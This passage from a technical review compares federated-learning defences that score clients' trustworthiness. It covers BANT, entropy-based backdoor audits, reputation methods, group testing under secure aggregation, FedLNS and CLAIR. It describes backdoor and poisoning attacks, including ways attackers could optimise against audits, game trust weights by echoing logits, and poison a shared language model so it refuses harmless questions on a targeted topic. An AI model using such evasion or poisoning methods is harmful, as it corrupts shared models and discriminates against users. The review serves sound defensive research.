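| Label flipping, 50% | 20.7 | 88.7 | 86.1 | 85.5 |
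| Sign flipping, 60% | 10.0 | 41.0 | 84.6 | 82.7 |
| Random gradients, 50% | 10.0 | 10.3 | 84.6 | 86.5 |
| Inner product, 70% | 10.0 | 10.6 | 72.5 | 62.3 |
| Little is Enough, 40% | 10.0 | 12.8 | 85.6 | 87.8 |

These results support the claim that the method can work with a malicious majority, at least against these attacks. With no attack, BANT lost 3.8 points and SimBANT lost none.

FLTrust, one of the rival methods, fell to 10% accuracy when half of the clients sent random gradients. This is hard to explain from its formula. A random vector with millions of entries is almost at right angles to any fixed vector, so FLTrust should give it almost no weight. The comparison may therefore understate how well FLTrust can work.

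SimBANT's score for CIFAR-10 is the cosine similarity between a client's predictions and the correct labels. Greater confidence in a wrong answer lowers this score, so a bad client can't gain trust by scaling up its logits. For the heart recordings, SimBANT instead compares clients' predictions with those of a model trained on the server.

BANT's theoretical guarantee covers only convex losses, which neural networks don't have. A variant called AutoBANT, which searches for the weights that minimise the trial loss, has a guarantee that also covers non-convex losses. Both error bounds include one term for the differences between clients and another for the limited amount of trial data, and longer training doesn't remove either. With only 100 trial images, AutoBANT failed to converge on CIFAR-10, though BANT and SimBANT remained stable.

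A small trial set can also miss a specialist's contribution. If 1% of patients have a disease, a random sample of 100 has no case of it 37% of the time. The server would then have no evidence that the specialist's update helps. A larger set with examples of every class would solve this and let the server measure per-class reliability itself instead of relying on clients' figures, as CRAD does. But such a set may be hard to collect for the diseases that only one hospital treats.

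BANT will also reward an update that lowers the trial loss while planting a backdoor. None of the five attacks in the main experiments does this.

### Confidence on meaningless inputs

A server or client that has the models themselves can look for backdoors with artificial inputs. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (Pan and Tang, 2026) presents such an audit for federations without a server, where clients exchange models with their neighbours. The auditing clients run each model on private probes. The image probes are random noise, a strong colour shift and a checkerboard with extreme brightness values. The text probes are random words, two alternating words and one word repeated many times.

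Each model's anomaly score is

$$\rho_{\mathrm{SEA}}=\max_{x}\Bigl[\max_k p_k(x)\,\bigl(1-H_{\mathrm{norm}}(x)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ for probe $x$ and $H_{\mathrm{norm}}$ is the normalised entropy. The outer maximum covers all the probes and their negatives. A prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a score of 0.88, while 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 has a score of 0.004.

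This reverses how confidence is usually interpreted. Low entropy on an ordinary photograph can mean that a model recognises the object, but noise contains nothing to recognise, so an honest model's predictions should have high entropy. A backdoored model needs large internal weights that push it towards the attacker's class whenever the trigger appears, and Pan and Tang argue that an input only slightly resembling the trigger can activate them. SD-CSFL also treats very low entropy as suspicious, but it uses recognisable synthetic images, on which an honest model may have low entropy because it recognises what they show.

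Honest models can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs, which weakens the argument. Pan and Tang assume that a network's internal features average zero on noise, but many networks use ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative, so an honest model may also favour one class. Comparing neighbours with each other helps only if honest models respond similarly to the probes.

An attacker could also train its model to be unsure about noise. Pan and Tang expect such a model to change its predictions abruptly when its internal features change slightly, so a second measure adds random noise to those features and calculates the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. A third checks for a few unusually strong internal activations. For each measure, the auditor calculates $Z$, the model's distance from the neighbours' median divided by the median of all such distances. It then updates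 its trust $Q$ in the neighbour:

$$r=e^{-(Z_1+Z_2+Z_3)},\qquad Q\leftarrow(1-\alpha)Q+\alpha r.$$

In the experiments, four of 20 clients performed audits. These auditors were either random clients or well-connected ones, and the other 16 clients gave them most of the weight they assigned to neighbours. The table shows accuracy, then backdoor success, both in per cent, with 30% of clients malicious. FLAME is a defence that clusters updates.

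| Task and network | FedAvg | FLAME | Random auditors | Well-placed auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, a few large hubs | 78.7 / 59.9 | 73.7 / 9.9 | 84.2 / 12.7 | 85.0 / 4.1 |
| Traffic signs, equal connections | 79.4 / 72.6 | 72.8 / 13.7 | 85.8 / 11.1 | 85.7 / 5.0 |
| Medical text, a few large hubs | 71.1 / 59.4 | 62.1 / 12.1 | 69.1 / 28.8 | 70.7 / 9.9 |
| Medical text, equal connections | 70.3 / 75.4 | 62.3 / 7.1 | 70.1 / 26.9 | 68.8 / 19.3 |

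The audit kept accuracy higher than FLAME did and greatly reduced the backdoor's success. But Pan and Tang didn't test the three measures separately, so their results don't show how much entropy contributed. The attackers disguised the size and direction of their updates to evade older defences, but they didn't try to evade the audit. Fewer than half of any auditor's neighbours were malicious.

The published trust rule also seems too strict. By construction, about half of the neighbours have a $Z$ of at least 1 on each measure. A neighbour with exactly 1 on all three gets a reward of only 0.05. If this repeats, its trust falls from its initial 0.5 towards 0.05, and the auditor ignores neighbours whose trust is below 0.4. An auditor that rejected nearly everyone would also avoid backdoors, so the success rates don't measure how well it distinguishes attackers from honest clients, and the paper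 gives no false positive rate.

In federated distillation, clients must see the probe inputs to make predictions on them. A malicious client could recognise these inputs as noise and return uniform probabilities, so the audit works only where clients share their models.

### Memory across rounds

Private probes don't help against a client that behaves honestly until it attacks. The server can keep a record of each client's behavior, as ExpGuard does, but it then has to decide how quickly past bad behavior should stop counting against a client.

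In the reputation method *FLARE*, Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) base a client's reputation on how consistently it performs, how unusual its updates are and how its behaviour changes over time. The server gives trusted clients full weight, reduces the weight of suspicious ones and excludes only the least trusted. Its standards for trust depend on how far training has progressed and how intense recent attacks have been.

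The server is more tolerant in early rounds and stricter in later ones. Being strict near the end helps against last-round attacks, but being tolerant early gives attackers time to build a reputation. An attacker might also sacrifice a few clients in obvious attacks to make the server stricter, which could lead it to exclude honest clients with unusual data.

Younesi and colleagues tested 100 clients on three image datasets, with 5% to 30% of the clients malicious. The attacks included adaptive ones and Statistical Mimicry, whose small drift accumulates over many rounds. They report up to 16% better robustness than rival methods, and convergence within 30% of the level without an attack. The 16% is a best case, and a gap of up to 30% is still large.

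In *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, Palit (2025) uses reinforcement learning to decide when to raise, lower or keep a client's trust. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each possible action. The evidence consists of each update's direction, its size and its effect on accuracy on the server's validation data. The underlying trust rule is

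$$TS^{t+1}=TS^t\,(1-\lambda A+\eta C),$$

where $A$ measures how anomalous the client is and $C$ how much it contributes. By default, $\lambda=0.3$ and $\eta=0.2$.

If $A$ and $C$ range from 0 to 1, an obvious attack cuts trust by 30% and a fully useful update raises it by 20%. A client could therefore attack in every third round and recover completely in between, since 0.7 × 1.2 × 1.2 is slightly more than 1. With $\eta=0.05$, recovery would take eight rounds instead of two. But an honest client that the server had wrongly penalised once would also need eight rounds.

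Palit's main test used ten clients, five of which took part in each round, and a backdoor attack in which 20% of participants were malicious. The AUC in the table is for separating malicious from honest clients.

| Round | Accuracy | Backdoor success | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 1.1% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 42.0% | 20.4% | 0.63 |
| 25 | 56.4% | 22.6% | 0.48 |
| 50 | 62.3% | 42.9% | 0.50 |

The backdoor became more successful as training continued, while the ability to identify attackers fell to chance. These results seem to contradict Palit's conclusion that accumulating evidence makes the model more robust. The backdoor's final success rate averaged 61% when clients' data differed most and 44% when the data were most similar. The study compares four ways of choosing actions but includes no established defence, and it reports no test with attackers who alternate between honest and malicious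 behaviour.

### Group tests when messages are hidden

Scoring each client's trustworthiness requires information about that client, which secure aggregation hides. In a common design, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have the values 3, 5 and 7, and the pairs use 40, 15 and 22 as their secret numbers. The clients might send 65, −20 and −30. Each message is meaningless alone, but the three add up to 15, as do the original values.

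If the messages are prediction vectors, the server receives only the average prediction, which doesn't show how confident each client was or which clients disagreed. Ten clients that are unsure between two classes can produce the same average as ten confident clients split evenly between those classes. Palit presents the Q-network as suitable for secure aggregation, but all three of its signals require individual updates.

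*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) recovers some information about individual clients by testing overlapping groups. Each group uses secure aggregation, and the server measures how well the group's combined model performs on validation data. Suppose the groups are {1, 3, 4}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 5}. If the second group performs well and the other two perform badly, clients 2, 4 and 5 are probably honest, so client 1 is the likely cause of the third group's failure. These tests don't show whether client 3 is honest.

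The researchers compared two ways of turning group results into client scores. FedGT uses all the group results to calculate how likely each client is to be malicious. Quality Inference uses simpler rules that raise clients' scores when their group does better than others and lower them when it does worse. As a baseline, the researchers gave the server access to individual updates and scored each by its cosine similarity to the combined update.

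The experiments used 15 clients over 20 rounds, with attackers who replaced every label with the next one. The table shows F1 scores for 1, 3, 5 and 7 attackers. An F1 score of 1 means a method found every attacker and flagged no honest client.

| Data | Quality Inference | FedGT | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 1.00 / 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.96 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
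| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 0.72 / 0.87 / 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.50 / 0.70 | 0.61 / 0.74 / 0.57 / 0.38 |
| Skin lesions, non-IID | 0.88 / 0.80 / 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.90 / 0.60 / 0.61 / 0.59 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 0.89 / 0.68 |

On non-IID CIFAR-10, Quality Inference did better than cosine similarity, even though cosine similarity had access to every individual update. One likely reason is that Quality Inference used labelled validation data, while cosine similarity measured only agreement with the other clients. Trusted data can therefore help more than access to individual updates.

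Replacing every label noticeably lowers a group's accuracy, but a backdoor might not lower it at all. A clustering step then divides the clients into suspects and others. Every detection experiment included at least one attacker, so none tested whether this step flags honest clients when there is no attacker.

Group tests weaken privacy as well. Xhemrishi and colleagues choose the groups so that the server can't work out any client's model from one round's results. But late in training, a client's model hardly changes between rounds. If the server tested eight different groups in each of two rounds, it would have 16 equations for 15 almost unchanged models, which might be enough to recover them. The researchers leave open how to design groups that prevent this.

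### What counts as evidence

A defence needs tests with attackers who optimise against its score. Pan and Tang describe a suitable objective for a backdoor attacker:

$$L_{\mathrm{clean}}+\kappa_0L_{\mathrm{backdoor}}+\kappa_1R.$$

The attacker minimises its loss on clean data, its loss on triggered data and a penalty $R$ for looking suspicious. In the experiments, $R$ penalised only updates of unusual size or direction. To test the entropy audit, $R$ should instead be the audit's own score, calculated on noise that the attacker generates to resemble the private probes, which it doesn't need to see. For BANT, $R$ could be the loss on data similar to the trial set. Researchers should try many values of $\kappa_1$ and report the most harmful result, including for attackers that behave honestly for the first several rounds.

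FLTrust's evaluation came closest to this standard, because its attackers knew the formula and optimised against it. Even so, a failed attack doesn't show that attacks the researchers didn't try would also fail.

The same tests should use non-IID data, with several degrees of difference between clients and at least one honest specialist, a client whose classes no other client has. Attackers are harder to detect when honest clients disagree. A method that works only on IID data may also be measuring how unusual a client is, so researchers should report how much weight the specialist gets.

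Finally, researchers should run the defence without any attackers and count how often it penalises honest clients. The F1 score can't measure this, because it is zero or undefined when there are no attackers.

Even a low false positive rate can exclude many honest clients. If two of 100 clients are malicious, a detector that catches 90% of attackers and flags 5% of honest clients will flag about five honest clients and two attackers. If exclusion is permanent and the errors are independent, a 5% error rate per round would remove about 92% of honest clients within 50 rounds. In practice, the errors are likely to fall mostly on the same few unusual clients.

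## Do the scores carry over to federated language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers, which assign each input to one of a few classes. Even Tri-LLM uses language models only to describe network attacks, and its clients don't train them. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and two answers with no words in common can both be right. Entropy and divergence therefore need new definitions, and both are harder to interpret.

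### Entropy per token and entropy over meanings

The simplest approach treats each next token as a classification. The server gives a client's model some text, calculates the entropy of its prediction at every position, and averages the results. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the maximum entropy is about 10.8 nats. But high token entropy may only mean that a sentence can continue in many ways.

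Semantic entropy ignores differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect false statements by language models. The server samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy over the groups. Suppose a model gives three wordings of the right answer with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and a wrong answer with a probability of 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 1.28, but the entropy over meanings is only 0.33. The method requires several samples per question and some way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Like other entropy scores, it is low for a model that always gives the same false answer.

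Some papers use the term "semantic entropy" for simpler measures. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) reports a "classification semantic entropy" that treats class labels as meanings, so it is the ordinary entropy of a classifier's predictions. The paper uses it to evaluate the shared model after training, not as a trust signal to determine how much each client counts.

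A few methods do use entropy as a signal. In *Adaptive Federated Distillation for Multi-Domain Non-IID Textual Data* (2025), a large language model sets the clients' weights from their training losses, F1 scores, logits and logit entropies. It follows no fixed formula, so nobody can calculate how much the entropy affects the weights. In *FedRAPP* (2026), which adapts models that process both images and text, clients tune a prompt on unlabelled data and report their entropy before and after. The server turns these self-reported numbers into reliability scores.

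### FedLNS

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) measures entropy but doesn't use it to judge clients. Its defence examines how each client changes the parameters of the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. These parameters are a small part of the model, so they are easier to compare than complete updates.

The server stores every client's most recent changes. For each parameter, it calculates the median change and the typical distance from that median, then scores a client by how unusual its changes are across all the parameters. It checks statistically whether the clients in the current round form one group or two. If there are two, it keeps the one with the less unusual changes. Because the medians cover clients from earlier rounds, attackers don't determine them just by being a majority in one round. With 40% of 200 clients malicious and 20 clients per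 round, attackers are a majority in about one round in nine.

Li and colleagues trained three small language models from scratch. Malicious clients replaced every token their model was supposed to predict with a random one. The table shows results for a GPT-style model trained on Wikipedia text, with IID data and 0%, 20% and 40% of clients malicious. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the average loss per token, so lower is better. The entropy is the average per token, although the paper calls it "token-level semantic entropy". Norm bounding limits the size of each update, the trimmed mean removes extreme values, and Multi-Krum averages several updates that lie close together.

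| Method | Perplexity | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 1,243 / 1,374 / 1,591 | 6.80 / 7.37 / 7.96 |
| Norm bounding | 1,809 / 1,986 / 2,684 | 6.55 / 8.31 / 9.69 |
| Median | 1,485 / 1,453 / 1,751 | 6.89 / 7.27 / 7.55 |
| Trimmed mean | 1,242 / 1,411 / 1,689 | 6.77 / 7.29 / 7.55 |
| Multi-Krum | 1,242 / 1,320 / 1,450 | 6.80 / 7.07 / 7.13 |
| FLAME | 1,324 / 1,345 / 1,524 | 7.11 / 7.20 / 6.96 |
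| FedLNS | 1,247 / 1,249 / 1,282 | 6.73 / 6.75 / 6.80 |

FedLNS's perplexity rose by 3%, compared with 28% for FedAvg and 15% for FLAME. FedLNS also had the lowest perplexity for the other two models when 40% of clients were malicious, with both IID and non-IID data. Some of those differences are uncertain. For a BERT-style model with non-IID data, FedLNS's perplexity was 658 and FedAvg's was 732, but both varied by more than 80 between runs.

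Entropy usually rose with perplexity, but not always. Without attackers, norm bounding had the lowest entropy and the highest perplexity of all seven methods. FLAME's entropy was slightly lower with 40% attackers than with none, although its perplexity was much higher. Li and colleagues warn that lower entropy doesn't necessarily mean greater correctness, and they interpret entropy together with perplexity.

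A server that sees only the entropy can't distinguish changes in accuracy from changes in calibration. A well-calibrated model's average loss equals its average entropy. Under norm bounding without attackers, the loss was 7.50 and the entropy 6.55, so the model was overconfident. With 40% attackers, the loss was 7.89 and the entropy 9.69, so it was underconfident.

Random tokens, like shuffled labels, leave no pattern to learn, so they are easy to detect. The tests don't include a client that consistently replaces one fact with another, and Li and colleagues exclude attackers who imitate honest clients' changes to the normalisation layers.

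### Choosing collaborators by similarity

A server can measure divergence by giving every client the same text and comparing their predictions for each next token. This keeps the positions aligned, but it tests how well the models predict someone else's text rather than what they would write. If the models write freely, their answers soon differ and later tokens no longer correspond. The server then has to compare whole answers, and it should count "at six" and "6 pm" as agreement. Comparison is even harder for AI agents, whose updates can be prompts, rules or graphs that a server can't simply average, as Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Federated Agent Optimization*.

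Wagner, Fan and Jaggi (2024), in *Personalized Collaborative Fine-Tuning for On-Device Large Language Models*, compare next-token predictions to decide whose updates a client should use. They adapt the method that Fan and colleagues developed for classifiers. Client $i$'s trust in client $j$ is

$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{-d_{il}}},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the sum of absolute differences between the two clients' logits on shared text. Unlike the earlier formula, this one contains no entropy.

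The clients fine-tune GPT-2 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, here equal to 0.47% of the model. The clients exchange these added parameters but also have to share their logits. For 100,000 tokens of shared text, each client would have to send about five billion logits, so Wagner and colleagues suggest sending only the largest ones for each position.

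The experiments used four to nine clients whose texts differed in topic or language. Trust based on predictions did better than both FedAvg and training alone, especially when the clients' texts differed more. An alternative in which each client tests its peers' models on its own private text also did better than both. It needs far more computation, since nine clients run 81 evaluations instead of nine.

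An honest client can get a low weight in this system simply because its data is different. For example, a client that writes French gains little from one that writes German. An attacker can also get a high weight by waiting for client $i$'s logits and sending them back unchanged. This makes the distance zero, so client $i$ gives the attacker as much trust as it gives itself, which is half of the total if all the other clients are far away. The attacker could then use that trust to send a harmful update. Testing a peer's actual model on private text would make this attack harder.

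None of these language-model studies tests a trust score that combines output entropy with divergence between clients, so it is unknown whether such a score works for generated text. Results for ten-class classifiers are weak evidence either way.

### Groups that really disagree

Many questions to a language model have no single right answer. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) studies such questions in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people prefer. Each client is a country. The data come from international opinion surveys with 2,554 multiple-choice questions and give the share of each country's respondents who chose each option.

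Suppose 70% of people in one country say that Germany has too much influence in the EU, 10% say too little and 20% say the right amount. In another country, the shares are 20%, 10% and 70%. The JS divergence between these two distributions is 0.15, but each can be accurate for its own country. Entropy also has a different meaning here, because a correct prediction for an evenly divided country has high entropy, and a confident prediction would be wrong.

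In each round, the server's model predicts the answers, and each country's local model returns a reward that depends on how well the predictions match that country. The server combines the rewards to train its model. Srewa and colleagues compared the average, minimum and maximum reward with an adaptive rule that gives country $g$ the coefficient

$$\alpha_g=\frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{(1-h_j)/0.1}},$$

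where $h_g$ measures how well the model has matched that country so far. A country with a score of 0.7 gets 7.4 times the coefficient of one with 0.9. A trust score based on agreement would do the opposite and give less weight to the country that the model matched badly.

The gains from this rule were modest. When the countries' rewards are similar enough, the rule switches to a plain average, so the two methods often gave the same results. In a test where the model ranked the answers, the adaptive rule raised the average match from 0.58 to 0.61. According to the paper's text, it also did best for the worst-served country, but the results table gives that country 0.45 under the adaptive rule and 0.47 under a plain average.

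Srewa and colleagues did not test malicious clients. Countries report their own rewards, so a dishonest one could report low rewards to seem badly served and gain influence. A server that excludes outliers has the opposite weakness, since a dishonest client could gain influence by appearing to agree with its peers.

### Poisoning a single topic

A client can also differ from the others on only one topic. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) shows that malicious clients can teach a shared language model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic or group while it answers other questions normally. If the model advises patients or summarises job applications, such refusals can lead to discrimination.

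In the federated tests, ten clients fine-tuned Llama 2 with LoRA. With one malicious client, the shared model refused 59% of questions about the targeted topics when that client only poisoned its data and 66% when it also manipulated training. The table shows the percentage of questions refused with two malicious clients and the Democratic Party as the target. Each cell gives the result for data poisoning first, then for manipulated training. FreqFed looks for the majority pattern in transformed updates, Mesas applies statistical tests, and AlignIns checks the updates' directions.

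| Defence | Targeted topic | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 / 98 | 13 / 2 |
| Multi-Krum | 92 / 96 | 11 / 2 |
| FreqFed | 94 / 97 | 10 / 3 |
| Mesas | 93 / 96 | 8.5 / 5 |
| AlignIns | 91 / 94 | 7 / 4 |

None of the defences made much difference, although they stopped more familiar backdoors. The model's helpfulness score under these defences was between 4.14 and 4.25 out of 5, compared with 4.23 without an attack. Its safety score fell from 95 to between 85 and 91.

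Al Mamun and colleagues argue that a model that already refuses some requests needs only a small change to refuse more often. In a test with Multi-Krum, the malicious updates were closer to the previous shared model than the honest ones were. A rule that gives clients higher scores for staying close to that model would therefore have scored the attackers above the honest clients.

All four defences inspect updates, so the experiments don't show how well scores based on outputs would work. Scores averaged over general probe data would probably miss the attack, as they can miss a backdoor, because few of the probe questions would concern the targeted topic. An entropy score might even favour the attacker, since refusals tend to use stock phrases whose next word is easy to predict.

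A more promising check would be for the server to ask each model pairs of questions that differ only in the group they mention, such as the same medical question from patients of different ethnicities. It could then compare each model's two answers, without relying on an honest majority of clients. But the server would have to guess which groups to include, and the attacks in the paper targeted groups as varied as lawyers, gamers and graduates of one university.

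### CLAIR

He, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment*, look for contaminated clients in the structure of their parameters. Their method, CLAIR, uses the fact that LoRA represents client $k$'s parameters as $W_k=W_0+B_kA_k$, where $W_0$ is the original model and $B_k$ and $A_k$ are small matrices. It assumes that good clients have nearly the same $A$ but may have different $B_k$. Subtracting two good clients' parameters then removes the original model:

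$$W_j-W_k\approx(B_j-B_k)A.$$

The server estimates the space of changes that $A$ allows from all the pairwise differences. If two clients' difference lies almost entirely within that space, they count as compatible. The server keeps clients that are compatible with at least half of the others. It then gives each client a new model,

$$\widetilde W_k=W_kP+\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}W_j(I-P),$$

where $C$ is the set of clients it kept and $P$ projects onto the shared space. Each client keeps its own parameters within that space, and the server averages only what lies outside it. Good clients can therefore differ in many ways without looking suspicious, which the entropy and divergence scores don't allow.

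He et al. tested CLAIR on a small Transformer that had to recognise a repeated sequence of letters and continue it. One of the ten clients had learned a mismatched version of the task, and CLAIR identified it in both experiments. The table shows the nine good clients' average accuracy in per cent, and includes a result for FedAvg with the contaminated client removed.

| Good clients' tasks | Training alone | FedAvg | FedAvg without contaminated client | CLAIR |
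|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 78.3 | 62.9 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| Different | 77.8 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 77.9 |

CLAIR avoided the damage that the contaminated client did to FedAvg, but it improved on training alone by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. When the good clients had different tasks, FedAvg did worse than training alone even without the contaminated client, so finding bad clients wasn't enough to make averaging worthwhile.

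In simulations with linear models and 40% of clients contaminated, CLAIR found nearly all the contaminated clients in the smaller problems but only 75% to 80% in the largest. The contaminated clients had unrelated parameters or a different task, and none tried to avoid detection. An attacker could make its changes outside the shared space just small enough to pass, but this would also limit how far it could move the average.
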